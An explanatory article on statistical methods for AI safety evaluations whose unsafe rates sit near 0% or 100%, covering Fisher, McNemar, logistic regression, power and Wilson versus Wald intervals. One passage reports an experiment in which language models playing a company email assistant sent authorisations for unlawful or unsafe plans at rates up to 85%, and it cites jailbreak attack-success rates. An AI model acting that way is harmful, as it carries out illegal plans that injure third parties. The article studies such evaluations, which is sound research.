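# Reporting safety evaluations when rates are near 0% or 100%: absolute rates and agreement estimates instead of significance tests

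## Safety rates, significance tests and the limits at 0% and 100%

In a safety evaluation, researchers send a fixed set of prompts to an AI system and count how many responses are safe or unsafe. The result is a percentage, and for current language models it is often very close to 0% or 100%, because a well-defended model refuses nearly every harmful request and a model under a successful attack may comply with nearly every one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes labels that fall mostly into one category as common in safety evaluation.

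Researchers often compare two systems with a significance test, which gives the probability of data at least as extreme as theirs if the systems did not differ. When rates are near 0% or 100%, some researchers instead report the rates, the counts behind them, and an estimate of how well the people or models that labelled the responses agree. Whether this is better depends on some elementary statistics and on why the rates are so close to 0% or 100%.

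### How an evaluation produces a rate

A single-turn test is the simplest design: researchers send one request and assess one response. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which describes the company's safety testing of Claude Opus 4.1, covers requests that clearly violate its usage policy and benign requests that touch on sensitive subjects. Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of the violating requests, with a stated uncertainty of ±0.29 percentage points.

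The judge in a safety evaluation is the person or model that decides which responses count as harmless. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the judge is the language model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. The "safe rate" is the share of responses that this judge classifies as safe, and the "attack success rate" is the remaining share. Both are absolute rates, meaning the number of responses with a given label divided by the total number of responses.

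A system with a safe rate of 100% has an unsafe rate of 0%, so the same result is at the ceiling (the highest possible rate) or the floor (the lowest), depending on which responses the researcher counts. The examples below count unsafe responses unless stated otherwise, so a very safe system is at the floor. A rate is "at" a limit if it equals the limit or is within a few events of it.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the latter half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether four models would notice that information was missing. Four judge models then scored each of the 200 responses, which gave 800 verdicts. Each model's rate is still based on 50 conversations, regardless of the number of judges.

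The choice of judge also affects the numerator, sometimes by a lot. On a subsample of 50 responses, Afrasyab found that the four judge models rated between 66% and 84% as appropriately cautious, while the stricter of two independent clinicians rated 52% that way. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of refusals across languages, the main judge marked 152 pilot responses from a Gemini model as unsafe. A second judge marked 413 of the same pilot responses as unsafe, including 147 of those 152.

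How a judge uses the scale can shift even the lowest scores. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots reinforce one-sided emotional attachment, used a graded scale and two judges, one of which rarely gave a zero. That judge scored responses as neutral when the other scored them as properly keeping their distance. The average score in the control condition was 0.289 with one judge and 1.207 with the other. Switching judges hardly changed the ranking of the systems, but it changed a substantial share of the individual significance results.

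### P-value, confidence interval, power and pairing

A rate is uncertain even when the judge has labelled every response. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual justification, which treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions that the researchers might have used. The observed rate estimates the system's rate over that population, which is what the researchers want to know. A different draw would have given a somewhat different rate, and a second run on the same questions might too, since language models do not always give the same answer. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, also treats an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result. In a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction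 for the number of comparisons.

A significance test usually starts from the null hypothesis that the two systems have the same underlying rate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 common misreadings, the first of which is treating the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. They also warn against taking a large p-value as proof of no difference, since many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well.

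A confidence interval is a range of values for the true rate, or for the difference between two rates. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value, provided the assumptions held. The percentage describes the procedure over many uses, although many readers mistake it for the chance that one particular published interval is right. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people interpret statistics, readers make fewer mistakes with estimates and intervals than with significance tests, but still often overstate the certainty that an interval gives.

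Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a stated size when the difference exists. It depends on the size of the difference, the number of prompts and the variability of the scores. Miller calculates that an evaluation needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points at the 0.05 level. This example assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which vary more than labels with rates near 0% or 100%, so the figure does not apply directly to a nearly perfect safety record. Greenland and colleagues note that if two studies each have 80% power and the difference is real, the chance that both reach significance is at most 64%, and the chance that only one does is 32%.

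The last distinction is between independent and paired comparison. In an independent comparison the researcher has two separate sets of responses and sets one overall rate against the other. In a paired comparison both systems have answered the same prompts, and the researcher compares them prompt by prompt. Write V for the variance of each system's estimated rate, variance being the square of the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. The variance of the difference is then:

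- independent: V(A) + V(B)
- paired: V(A) + V(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

When both systems tend to fail on the same prompts, the covariance is positive and the paired comparison is more precise without requiring more prompts. With yes-or-no labels, only the discordant pairs contribute to the difference between the systems. These are the prompts on which one system's response was safe and the other's unsafe.

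The same data can support both analyses. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) first compared rates of unsafe answers between groups of conversations. It then paired each conversation whose framing agreed with the medical evidence with one whose framing went against it, keeping the model, treatment and conversation format the same, and counted how often the label changed within a pair.

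All of these calculations depend on the number of independent observations. Ten paraphrases of each of 20 questions make 200 prompts, but if a system treats the paraphrases alike, they may carry little more information than 20 prompts would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases. The correction can be large. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

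### Why variance shrinks towards the limits

Give each unsafe response the value 1 and each safe response the value 0, and let p be the true probability of an unsafe response. The average value is p. Since 1 and 0 are their own squares, the average of the squared values is also p, and the variance of a single label is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent responses divides this by n:

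variance of the observed rate = p(1 − p)/n

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. A system that complies with half of all harmful requests might easily comply with 90 requests in one set of 200 and 110 in the next, whereas a system that never complies will comply with zero in every set. The table shows the effect for 200 prompts.

| True unsafe rate | Unsafe responses expected in 200 | Standard error, percentage points | Standard error as a share of the rate |
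|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 3.5 | 7% |
| 10% | 20 | 2.1 | 21% |
| 5% | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 1.5% | 3 | 0.86 | 57% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.50 | 100% |

The two right-hand columns move in opposite directions because an evaluation near 0% measures the rate precisely in absolute terms but poorly relative to its size. It can determine the rate to within a percentage point or so, which is enough to show that unsafe responses are rare. With 200 prompts, a researcher can easily tell 1% from 20% but probably can't tell 0.5% from 1%, even though a system with a 1% rate fails twice as often. For a product that answers millions of requests, that difference may matter a good deal.

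The true rate p is unknown, so the usual formula for the standard error uses the observed rate instead. If the observed rate is exactly zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies there is no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) identifies this as an obvious failure of the standard method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). For example, a system that responds unsafely 1% of the time has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of giving no unsafe responses to 200 independent prompts. The true standard error is 0.7 percentage points, but the formula would then give zero. Other interval formulas avoid this problem.

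### Two causes of a floor or ceiling

An unsafe rate of 0% can mean that the system responds safely almost every time to requests of the kind tested, or that the items were so easy that even systems that differ a good deal elsewhere would all have passed. An unsafe rate of 100% may reflect a system with no effective safeguards, or an attack so strong that it defeats good and bad safeguards alike. The same problem occurs in intelligence testing, where preschool children, even bright ones, will mostly score near the bottom on a test written for adults.

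The rate alone does not show which cause is responsible, but results from other systems on the same items help. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, eight models answered direct requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with no attack and no added defence. Six had safe rates between 94.8% and 100%, while Pangu-Embedded-7B-Think had 75.0% and DeepSeek-7B-Chat had 54.8%. These two lower rates show that not every model would pass the prompts, so the high rates do reflect something about the other six. The same prompts are still too easy to separate the top three models, whose rates lie between 99.8% and 100%, so both causes can be present at once.

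Commentators on the system cards of the large AI companies have mostly suspected that near-perfect scores reflect easy test items. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's test with violating requests saturated once Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 99.78%, and turned to the model's refusal rate on benign requests, which was also near its limit, at 0.23%. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objected that GPT-5.4-Thinking's score of 99.8% on one OpenAI test was far too high for a realistic test. But the same post records that the newer GPT-5.5 dropped to 96.3% on that test. A high score is therefore a reason to suspect that the items are too easy, but it does not prove that they can no longer detect a decline.

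One response is to write harder items. Anthropic has listed experimental "higher-difficulty" evaluations beside its standard ones, for both violating and benign requests. But even when easy items aren't the cause of a rate near 0%, the result holds only for the conditions tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment evaluations does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

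### The example: 0 of 200 against 3 of 200

Suppose researchers write 200 harmful requests, none of them a variant of another, and send each one once to system A and once to system B. A single judge labels all 400 responses without knowing which system produced them. System A gives 0 unsafe responses and system B gives 3, so their absolute unsafe rates are 0% and 1.5%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points.

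Since both systems answered the same prompts, the researchers can also lay the results out in pairs:

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 197 | 3 |
| **A unsafe** | 0 | 0 |

The two totals alone usually don't determine the entries in this table, but here they do because A had no unsafe responses. Each of B's unsafe responses must therefore be paired with a safe one from A. This gives three discordant pairs, all in A's favour, and 197 prompts on which both systems responded safely.

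When so few responses are labeled unsafe, a few errors by the judge can also change the result. Suppose that neither system ever responds unsafely, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as unsafe. Each system would then receive an average of two unsafe labels per 200 responses, and a result of 0 against 3 would not be unusual. If the judge is too lenient instead, it may miss unsafe responses from both systems.

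In this example, the two systems gave only three unsafe responses between them, so a p-value would probably tell the researchers little. It would probably also add little if one system gave 0 unsafe responses and the other 200, because the difference would be obvious from the counts. The researchers could instead report 0 of 200 and 3 of 200 with an interval for each, and have a second judge label the same responses to see how often the two judges agree. Unlike a p-value, these figures would show how often each system responded unsafely and how consistently the judges labelled the responses. However, *aipsy-judge* (2026) warns that high agreement near the limits may come merely from scores that bunch at the ceiling.

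## What significance tests can and cannot show near the limits

If system A gives 0 unsafe responses in 200 and system B gives 3 in 200, the p-value for the difference can be anywhere from 0.04 to almost 1, depending on which significance test the researcher chooses. Most of this spread comes from approximations that are unreliable with only a few events. Exact tests avoid those approximations, but they can rarely detect a difference with so few unsafe responses.

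### The z-test

The z-test divides the difference between two observed rates by the estimated standard error of that difference. With n responses from each system:

z = (p_B − p_A) / √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n]

If the true rates are equal and n is large, z roughly follows a normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05.

As with a single rate, the estimated standard error is zero when neither system has given an unsafe response, or when every response from both systems is unsafe. Then z is 0/0, and there is no p-value. A common variant of the test, which pools the two systems to estimate a single rate, fails in the same two cases.

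With only a few events, the formula gives a result, but it can be unreliable. For 0 against 3 of 200, it gives z = 1.75 and p = 0.08. One more unsafe response from B would lower the p-value to 0.04, which is conventionally significant, while the exact calculation described below gives 0.12. The formula relies on the normal curve, which is smooth and symmetrical, but counts that average two or three are discrete and skewed. Bowyer and colleagues simulated comparisons between two systems and found that normal-theory intervals for the difference contained the true value far less often than they should when each system had few responses. The test has the same weakness, because it rejects the null hypothesis exactly when the matching interval excludes zero.

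### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test needs no normal approximation. It takes the total number of unsafe responses as given, here 3 out of 400, and asks how they would fall if it made no difference which system had produced a response. The three unsafe responses would then be a random draw from the 400. The probability that all three came from B is

(200/400) × (199/399) × (198/398) = 0.124

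The opposite result, with all three from A, is equally probable, so the two-sided p-value is 0.248.

Each further unsafe response from B multiplies the p-value by slightly less than one half. The number of responses per system barely affects the p-value, as long as it is much larger than the number of unsafe responses. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) includes comparisons that illustrate this. The researchers trained language models on different constitutions, which are written lists of principles for a model to follow. One constitution described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, and another described an agent subordinate to human authority. The researchers then sent the models harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and used Fisher's test where the expected counts were small. The rows with 22, 40 and 53 responses in the following table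 come from their results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Unsafe responses | Responses per system | Unsafe rates | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 3 | 40 | 0% and 7.5% | 0.241 |
| 0 against 3 | 200 | 0% and 1.5% | 0.248 |
| 0 against 5 | 22 | 0% and 22.7% | 0.048 |
| 0 against 5 | 53 | 0% and 9.4% | 0.057 |
| 0 against 5 | 100 | 0% and 5% | 0.059 |
| 0 against 6 | 100 | 0% and 6% | 0.029 |

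With 24 or fewer responses per system, five unsafe responses from one system and none from the other are enough for a significant difference. With 25 or more, it takes six against none, however many responses the researchers collect. Six unsafe responses are a rate of 6% in a run of 100 and 0.06% in a run of 10,000.

The first two rows also show that the p-value does not measure how low the unsafe rates are. A result of 0 unsafe responses against 3 gives p of about 0.25 whether each system answered 40 prompts, 200 or 20,000. With 20,000 prompts, the result would show that both systems respond unsafely less than once in a thousand times, but with 40, system B might well have an unsafe rate above 10%.

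### Why the false-alarm rate falls so far below 5%

A false alarm is a significant result when the two systems do not differ. Testing at the 0.05 level is supposed to give false alarms in 5% of such comparisons. For a continuous measurement, the rate is exactly 5%, because the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when there is no difference.

Counts are discrete, so only certain p-values can occur. Suppose two systems each answer 200 prompts and give three unsafe responses in total. These can split 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 or 0–3. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.248 for 3–0 and 0–3, and 1 for the other two splits, so the total alone rules out a significant result. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* shows the same effect with 10,000 simulated comparisons between two groups of ten. Even with a true rate of 50%, the p-values from Fisher's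 test piled up on a few values instead of spreading evenly.

Near 0% the effect is much larger. Suppose two systems both have a true unsafe rate of 1% and each gives 100 responses. Together they will produce two unsafe responses on average, and five or fewer in about 98% of such experiments. That is too few for a significant difference, however they are split between the systems. A significant result therefore requires an unusually high total and a very uneven split, typically none from one system and at least six from the other. This happens in about 0.04% of experiments, or one in 2,500.

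Statisticians call a test conservative when it rejects less often than its stated level. According to *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, the conservatism of Fisher's test is mainly due to discreteness, which affects tests that take the total as given much more than tests that don't. In the example with 100 responses each, the z-test would raise a false alarm about 1.3% of the time, which is also below 5% but more than thirty times the rate of Fisher's test. So scarce events explain only part of the conservatism, and a later section covers tests that are less conservative.

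An old test proposed by the statistician Tocher brings the false-alarm rate to exactly 5% by using a random draw to decide borderline cases. Few researchers have used it, and a finding about an AI system is hard to defend if it depended on something like a coin toss.

Discreteness affects other exact tests too. *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, which compares classifiers by their ranks, reports an actual false-alarm rate of a little over 3% for a nominal 5% in its smallest setting. That is much closer to the nominal rate than 0.04% is.

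Fisher's test remains valid at the 5% level in all of these cases, because it raises false alarms at most 5% of the time. A false-alarm rate of 0.04% is well below that limit and gives no reason to distrust a significant difference near the floor. However, almost every real difference of a realistic size will also come out as non-significant, so a non-significant result does not show that the systems are equally safe.

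### McNemar's test for paired results

Fisher's test treats the two sets of responses as independent. When both systems have answered the same prompts, McNemar's test is the usual choice. It uses only the discordant pairs, which are the prompts where the two systems' outcomes differ. *TRIAGE* (2026), a guide to assessing clinical AI models, lists comparing two classifiers on the same data as one use of McNemar's test.

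The exact version works like a series of coin tosses. If the systems do not differ, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the calculation: add up the binomial probabilities of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, then double the sum. When all k discordant pairs favour the same system, this comes to

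p = 2 × (1/2)^k

In a two-sided exact McNemar test, three discordant pairs in the same direction give a p-value of 0.25, five give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six. If one pair goes in the other direction, the minimum rises to nine pairs, split 8–1, because a 7–1 split gives 0.070.

The paired test does not use the prompts on which both systems did the same thing. In the example, A and B both responded safely to 197 prompts, and the p-value would still be 0.25 with 19,700 such prompts. Pairing also has no advantage here over Fisher's exact test, which gives a p-value of 0.248, because one system had no failures and so the two had none in common.

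An approximate version of the test divides the difference between the two discordant counts by the square root of their sum. It is undefined when there are no discordant pairs, and it can disagree with the exact version when there are only a few. Fagerland and colleagues show this with a study of 21 children, in which seven developed a breathing problem after a transplant and one no longer had it. The approximate test gave p = 0.034 and the exact test gave p = 0.070.

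Fagerland and colleagues also calculated the false-alarm rate of each version of the test in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs. The exact test's rate averaged 2.0% instead of the intended 5%, and only 0.9% in scenarios with 30 pairs or fewer. They note that their scenarios give extra weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, so the average exaggerates the problem for an ordinary study. This matters less for safety evaluations, where rates near 0% and 100% are common. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact test and prefer a less conservative variant.

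The shortage of discordant pairs can be a problem even when rates are somewhat above 0%. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave three AI research agents 70 consulting tasks. To be accepted, a report had to meet a high standard on both automatic checks and expert ratings. OpenAI's agent met it on 15.7% of the tasks, and Anthropic's and Google's agents each met it on 12.9%. All three agents failed on 45 of the 70 tasks, so those tasks contributed no discordant pairs to the McNemar tests, and every p-value was above 0.79.

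The same reports also received a combined score from 0 to 100. On that scale, OpenAI's agent led Anthropic's by 22.9 points (p = 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons). Asthana and colleagues' data could therefore separate two of the agents, but reducing each report to a pass or a fail discarded most of the information. The graded score and the pass rate measure different things, though, because an agent can raise its graded score by avoiding disastrous reports without producing more acceptable ones.

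### Logistic regression with an empty group

Researchers often turn to logistic regression when they want to study several factors at once, such as the model, the type of request and the amount of training. It works with the odds of an unsafe response, which are the probability of an unsafe response divided by the probability of a safe one. For two systems the equation is

log(odds of an unsafe response) = a + b × system

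where "system" is 0 for A and 1 for B. The software looks for the values of a and b that make the observed data most probable. For system B in the example, the best estimate of the odds is 3/197, and its logarithm is −4.2. For system A the odds are 0/200, and zero has no finite logarithm.

If the log odds for A were −5, the probability of seeing no unsafe responses in 200 would be 0.26. At −7 it would be 0.83, and at −9 it would be 0.98. Lower values always fit the data better, so no finite value fits best, which statisticians call separation. The estimate of a therefore goes to minus infinity, and the estimate of b, which measures the difference between the systems, goes to plus infinity.

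Software usually stops after a fixed number of steps or when the improvement becomes very small, then prints the values it has reached, often without a clear warning. Typically b is large and its standard error is many times larger. The usual p-value comes from a Wald test, which divides the estimate by its standard error, so it is close to 1 even if A gave 0 unsafe responses and B gave 200. A reader who sees only the p-value could wrongly conclude that there is no evidence of a difference.

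A likelihood-ratio test on the same regression avoids the infinite estimate. It compares how probable the data are with and without the term for the system, and both of those probabilities are finite. But it still relies on a large-sample approximation. These are the p-values for 0 against 3 of 200:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test in logistic regression | 0.04 |
| z-test | 0.08 |
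| McNemar's test, approximate | 0.08 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.25 |
| McNemar's test, exact | 0.25 |
| Wald test in logistic regression | close to 1 |

A researcher who tried all of these tests could choose whether to report a significant difference, so anyone who plans to use one near the limits should name it before seeing the data.

Del Pinal and colleagues used logistic regression for a questionnaire on which the rates ran from about 15% to 55%, and it worked normally. On the harassment requests in HarmBench, three of their models had unsafe rates of exactly 0%, so the same regression would have had no finite estimates for that category. Penalised regression, described in a later section, keeps the estimates finite.

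### Correcting for many comparisons

Safety evaluations usually involve more than one comparison, because researchers test several systems on several kinds of request. If ten independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. To reduce this risk, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests a p-value must be below 0.005 to count as significant.

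Correcting for multiple comparisons raises a requirement that is already hard to meet near the limits. For a single comparison, the exact McNemar test needs six discordant pairs, all in one direction, to reach significance. It needs seven with three comparisons, nine with ten and eleven with thirty.

Near the limits, the correction also guards against more false alarms than are likely to occur. In the earlier example with a true rate of 1% and 100 responses from each system, the chance of any false alarm across ten uncorrected Fisher tests is at most 0.4%. A comparison with only three events can't produce a false alarm, but the ordinary Bonferroni correction still counts it when dividing the threshold, which makes it harder for comparisons with more events to reach significance. Researchers can't simply drop the correction, because some of their comparisons may lie well away from the limits,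 where the false alarm rate of each uncorrected test is close to 5%.

### How many responses a test would need

Power calculations show how large an evaluation must be to detect a given difference. Take a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power. The standard approximation for the number of responses per system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true unsafe rates. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. The expression in square brackets is the variance of one response from each system.

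For rates of 1% and 2%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n = 7.85 × 295, or about 2,300 responses per system. The table shows what happens as both systems become safer but one remains twice as unsafe as the other.

| True unsafe rates | Responses needed per system | Unsafe responses expected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | 20 and 39 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
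| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | about 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

The last column barely changes. To show that one system fails twice as often as another, researchers need roughly 24 failures from the safer system and 47 from the other. If both failure rates are ten times lower, finding that many failures takes ten times as many prompts. The formula uses a normal approximation, so Fisher's test needs somewhat more responses, around 2,500 per system to distinguish failure rates of 1% and 2%.

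These figures assume independent responses, so running 300 prompts eight times cannot replace running 2,400 different ones. Pairing results by prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed if the systems fail on the same ones. For example, if A fails on 1% of prompts and B fails on those plus another 1%, every discordant pair favours A, and the exact McNemar test needs about 790 prompts for 80% power. If the failures are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number needed.

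Suppose the true rates of unsafe responses in the running example match the observed rates, 0% for A and 1.5% for B. The test is then significant only if B gives at least six unsafe responses in 200, which has a probability of about 8%. The researchers could have calculated beforehand that a non-significant result was very likely whether or not B was less safe, and that they would need about 530 prompts for 80% power.

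### One system near 0% and the other near 100%

Significance tests have ample power when one system's rate is 0% and the other's is 100%. If A gives 0 unsafe responses in 200 and B gives 200, Fisher's p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁹. Even 0 of 4 against 4 of 4 gives 0.029. With 0 of 3 against 3 of 3 the p-value is 0.10, so in a very small pilot study the test can still show that a complete contrast might be due to chance. In an evaluation of ordinary size, the two rates alone make it clear that chance is not the explanation.

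A second experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues has comparisons of both kinds in one table. The models played a company's email assistant. An expert at the company had warned in writing that a plan was unlawful or unsafe, management had overruled the expert, and the assistant was told to send the authorisation. Each model went through ten such scenarios, 240 or 270 times each, and a judge model recorded how often it sent the authorisation. Besides the virtuous and subordinate models, the experiment included one trained on a minimal constitution that only told it to be virtuous. The table gives four of the ten scenarios.

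| Scenario | Virtuous | Minimal | Subordinate | p, virtuous against minimal | p, virtuous against subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a former client's credentials | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.8% | 0.499 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Unlawful payroll deduction | 4.1% | 9.3% | 70.7% | 0.016 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵⁷ |
| Export of a toxic chemical | 3.3% | 7.1% | 69.6% | 0.064 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵¹ |
| Launch of a risky drug | 48.3% | 37.1% | 85.0% | 0.013 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

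In the first row, the virtuous model sent the authorisation 0 times in 240 and the minimal model twice. With two events in total, Fisher's test can give only a p-value of 0.499 or 1, so the published 0.499 is the strongest possible result. The counts are more useful than the p-value because they show that both models almost always refused in this scenario.

The payroll scenario has the opposite problem. Its rates of 4.1% and 70.7% are not quite at the limits, but they are so far apart that a p-value on the order of 10⁻⁵⁷ adds nothing. Such p-values also don't help in comparing scenarios. The gap between the virtuous and the subordinate model is almost the same for the payroll deduction (66.6 percentage points) as for the chemical export (66.3), but the payroll p-value is about two million times smaller, mainly because each model went through the payroll scenario 270 times and the export scenario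 240 times. The drug scenario has a wider gap than the credentials scenario (36.7 points against 28.8) but a larger p-value.

A test can help with the comparisons in between, where it isn't obvious from the rates whether a gap could be due to chance. The virtuous and minimal models differ by 5.2 points on the payroll deduction and by 11.2 points, in the other direction, on the drug launch. Del Pinal and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for the thirty scenario-level tests in their table would set the threshold at 0.0017. Neither of these two differences would then be significant, but all the differences between the subordinate model and the other two still would be.

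Each scenario is a single prompt that the researchers ran many times, so even a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁷ applies only to how the models respond to that one prompt. For the overall comparison, Del Pinal and colleagues treated the ten scenarios as ten observations and obtained p = 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. If they had instead treated all 2,460 responses from each model as independent, the p-value would have been below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The pooled rates are 8.5% and 63.0% in both cases.

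## Reporting the rate, its count and a valid interval

An unsafe rate of 0% could come from 20 responses or from 20,000, so a reader needs the count as well as the percentage. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures by AI developers, Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. A reader can calculate an interval from those two numbers, but the usual formula fails near 0% and 100%, and every formula depends on how many of the responses are independent.

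### A fixed list of prompts or a wider population

A result of 3 unsafe responses in 200 can describe how the system responded to those 200 prompts, or estimate how it would respond to all the prompts they represent. A developer who runs the same prompts on every new version to check for regressions may care only about those prompts. A claim that a system refuses harmful requests in general is about a wider population, so the choice of prompts adds uncertainty.

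Responses can vary in both cases. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) studied its effect in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, using questions on coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature 0, with other sources of randomness removed, a model gives the same answer every time, so its probability of success on a question is either 0 or 1. In one of the two common patterns, the model always failed a question at temperature 0 but sometimes answered it correctly at a higher temperature. None of the questions concerned safety, but refusals presumably behave similarly, so a system that refuses a request at temperature 0 may still have a small chance of complying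 at the temperature its users get.

Let pᵢ be the probability of an unsafe response to prompt i, and p the average of these probabilities. If the system answers each of n prompts once, the variance of the observed rate is

- for a fixed list: (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/n
- for a wider population: p(1 − p)/n

The variance for a population of prompts exceeds the variance for a fixed list by the variance of pᵢ, each prompt's chance of an unsafe response, divided by n. Suppose the overall rate p is 1.5%. If 3 of the 200 prompts always produce an unsafe response and the other 197 never do, every run gives exactly 3 unsafe responses, so the variance for the fixed list is zero. If every prompt has the same 1.5% chance, the choice of prompts makes no difference and the two variances are equal. The usual intervals use p(1 − p)/n, so they are generally somewhat wider than necessary for a fixed list.

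Researchers who ran a fixed list at temperature 0 can therefore report 3 of 200 without an interval, as long as they draw no conclusions about other prompts or settings. Most safety claims go beyond the list, and the intervals below assume that the prompts are a random sample from a population and that the judge's labels are correct.

### The Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

Write k for the number of unsafe responses among n, p̂ for the observed rate k/n, and z for 1.96, the value that corresponds to 95% confidence. The Wald interval, which most textbooks teach first, is

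p̂ ± z√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

The estimated standard error is zero when no responses are unsafe or all of them are, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% in the first case and from 100% to 100% in the second. With one, two or three unsafe responses in 200, the interval's lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a rate.

Both problems arise because the formula estimates the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval uses the standard error that would apply if a candidate rate p were the true one. It contains every p for which

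|p̂ − p| ≤ z√[p(1 − p)/n]

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With no unsafe responses, the condition reduces to p² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n, so the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²). System A in the running example had 0 unsafe responses in 200, so its upper limit is 3.84/203.84, or 1.88%.

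The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer unsafe responses would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have a probability of 2.5%. Software usually has to find these limits numerically, but with no unsafe responses the upper limit has a simple form. The probability of seeing none in n is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.025 gives

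upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 200 the upper limit is 1.83%. The free Python library SciPy calculates both the Wilson and the Clopper-Pearson interval.

| Unsafe responses | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.88% | 0% to 1.83% |
| 1 of 200 | −0.48% to 1.48% | 0.09% to 2.78% | 0.01% to 2.75% |
| 3 of 200 | −0.18% to 3.18% | 0.51% to 4.32% | 0.31% to 4.32% |
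| 100 of 200 | 43.1% to 56.9% | 43.1% to 56.9% | 42.9% to 57.1% |
| 200 of 200 | 100% to 100% | 98.12% to 100% | 98.17% to 100% |

At 100 of 200, the choice of interval hardly matters. At 3 of 200, the result for system B, the Wald upper limit is more than a percentage point below the other two. The intervals for A and B overlap, but a proper comparison of the two systems needs an interval for the difference between them.

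### How often each interval contains the true rate

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic, and far more widely so than statisticians had appreciated. They concluded that common textbook rules about when the interval is safe to use can't be trusted.

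For 200 independent responses and a low true rate, the coverage follows directly from binomial probabilities:

| True unsafe rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 15% | 85% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| 1.4% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| 1.5% | 80% | 97% | 99% |

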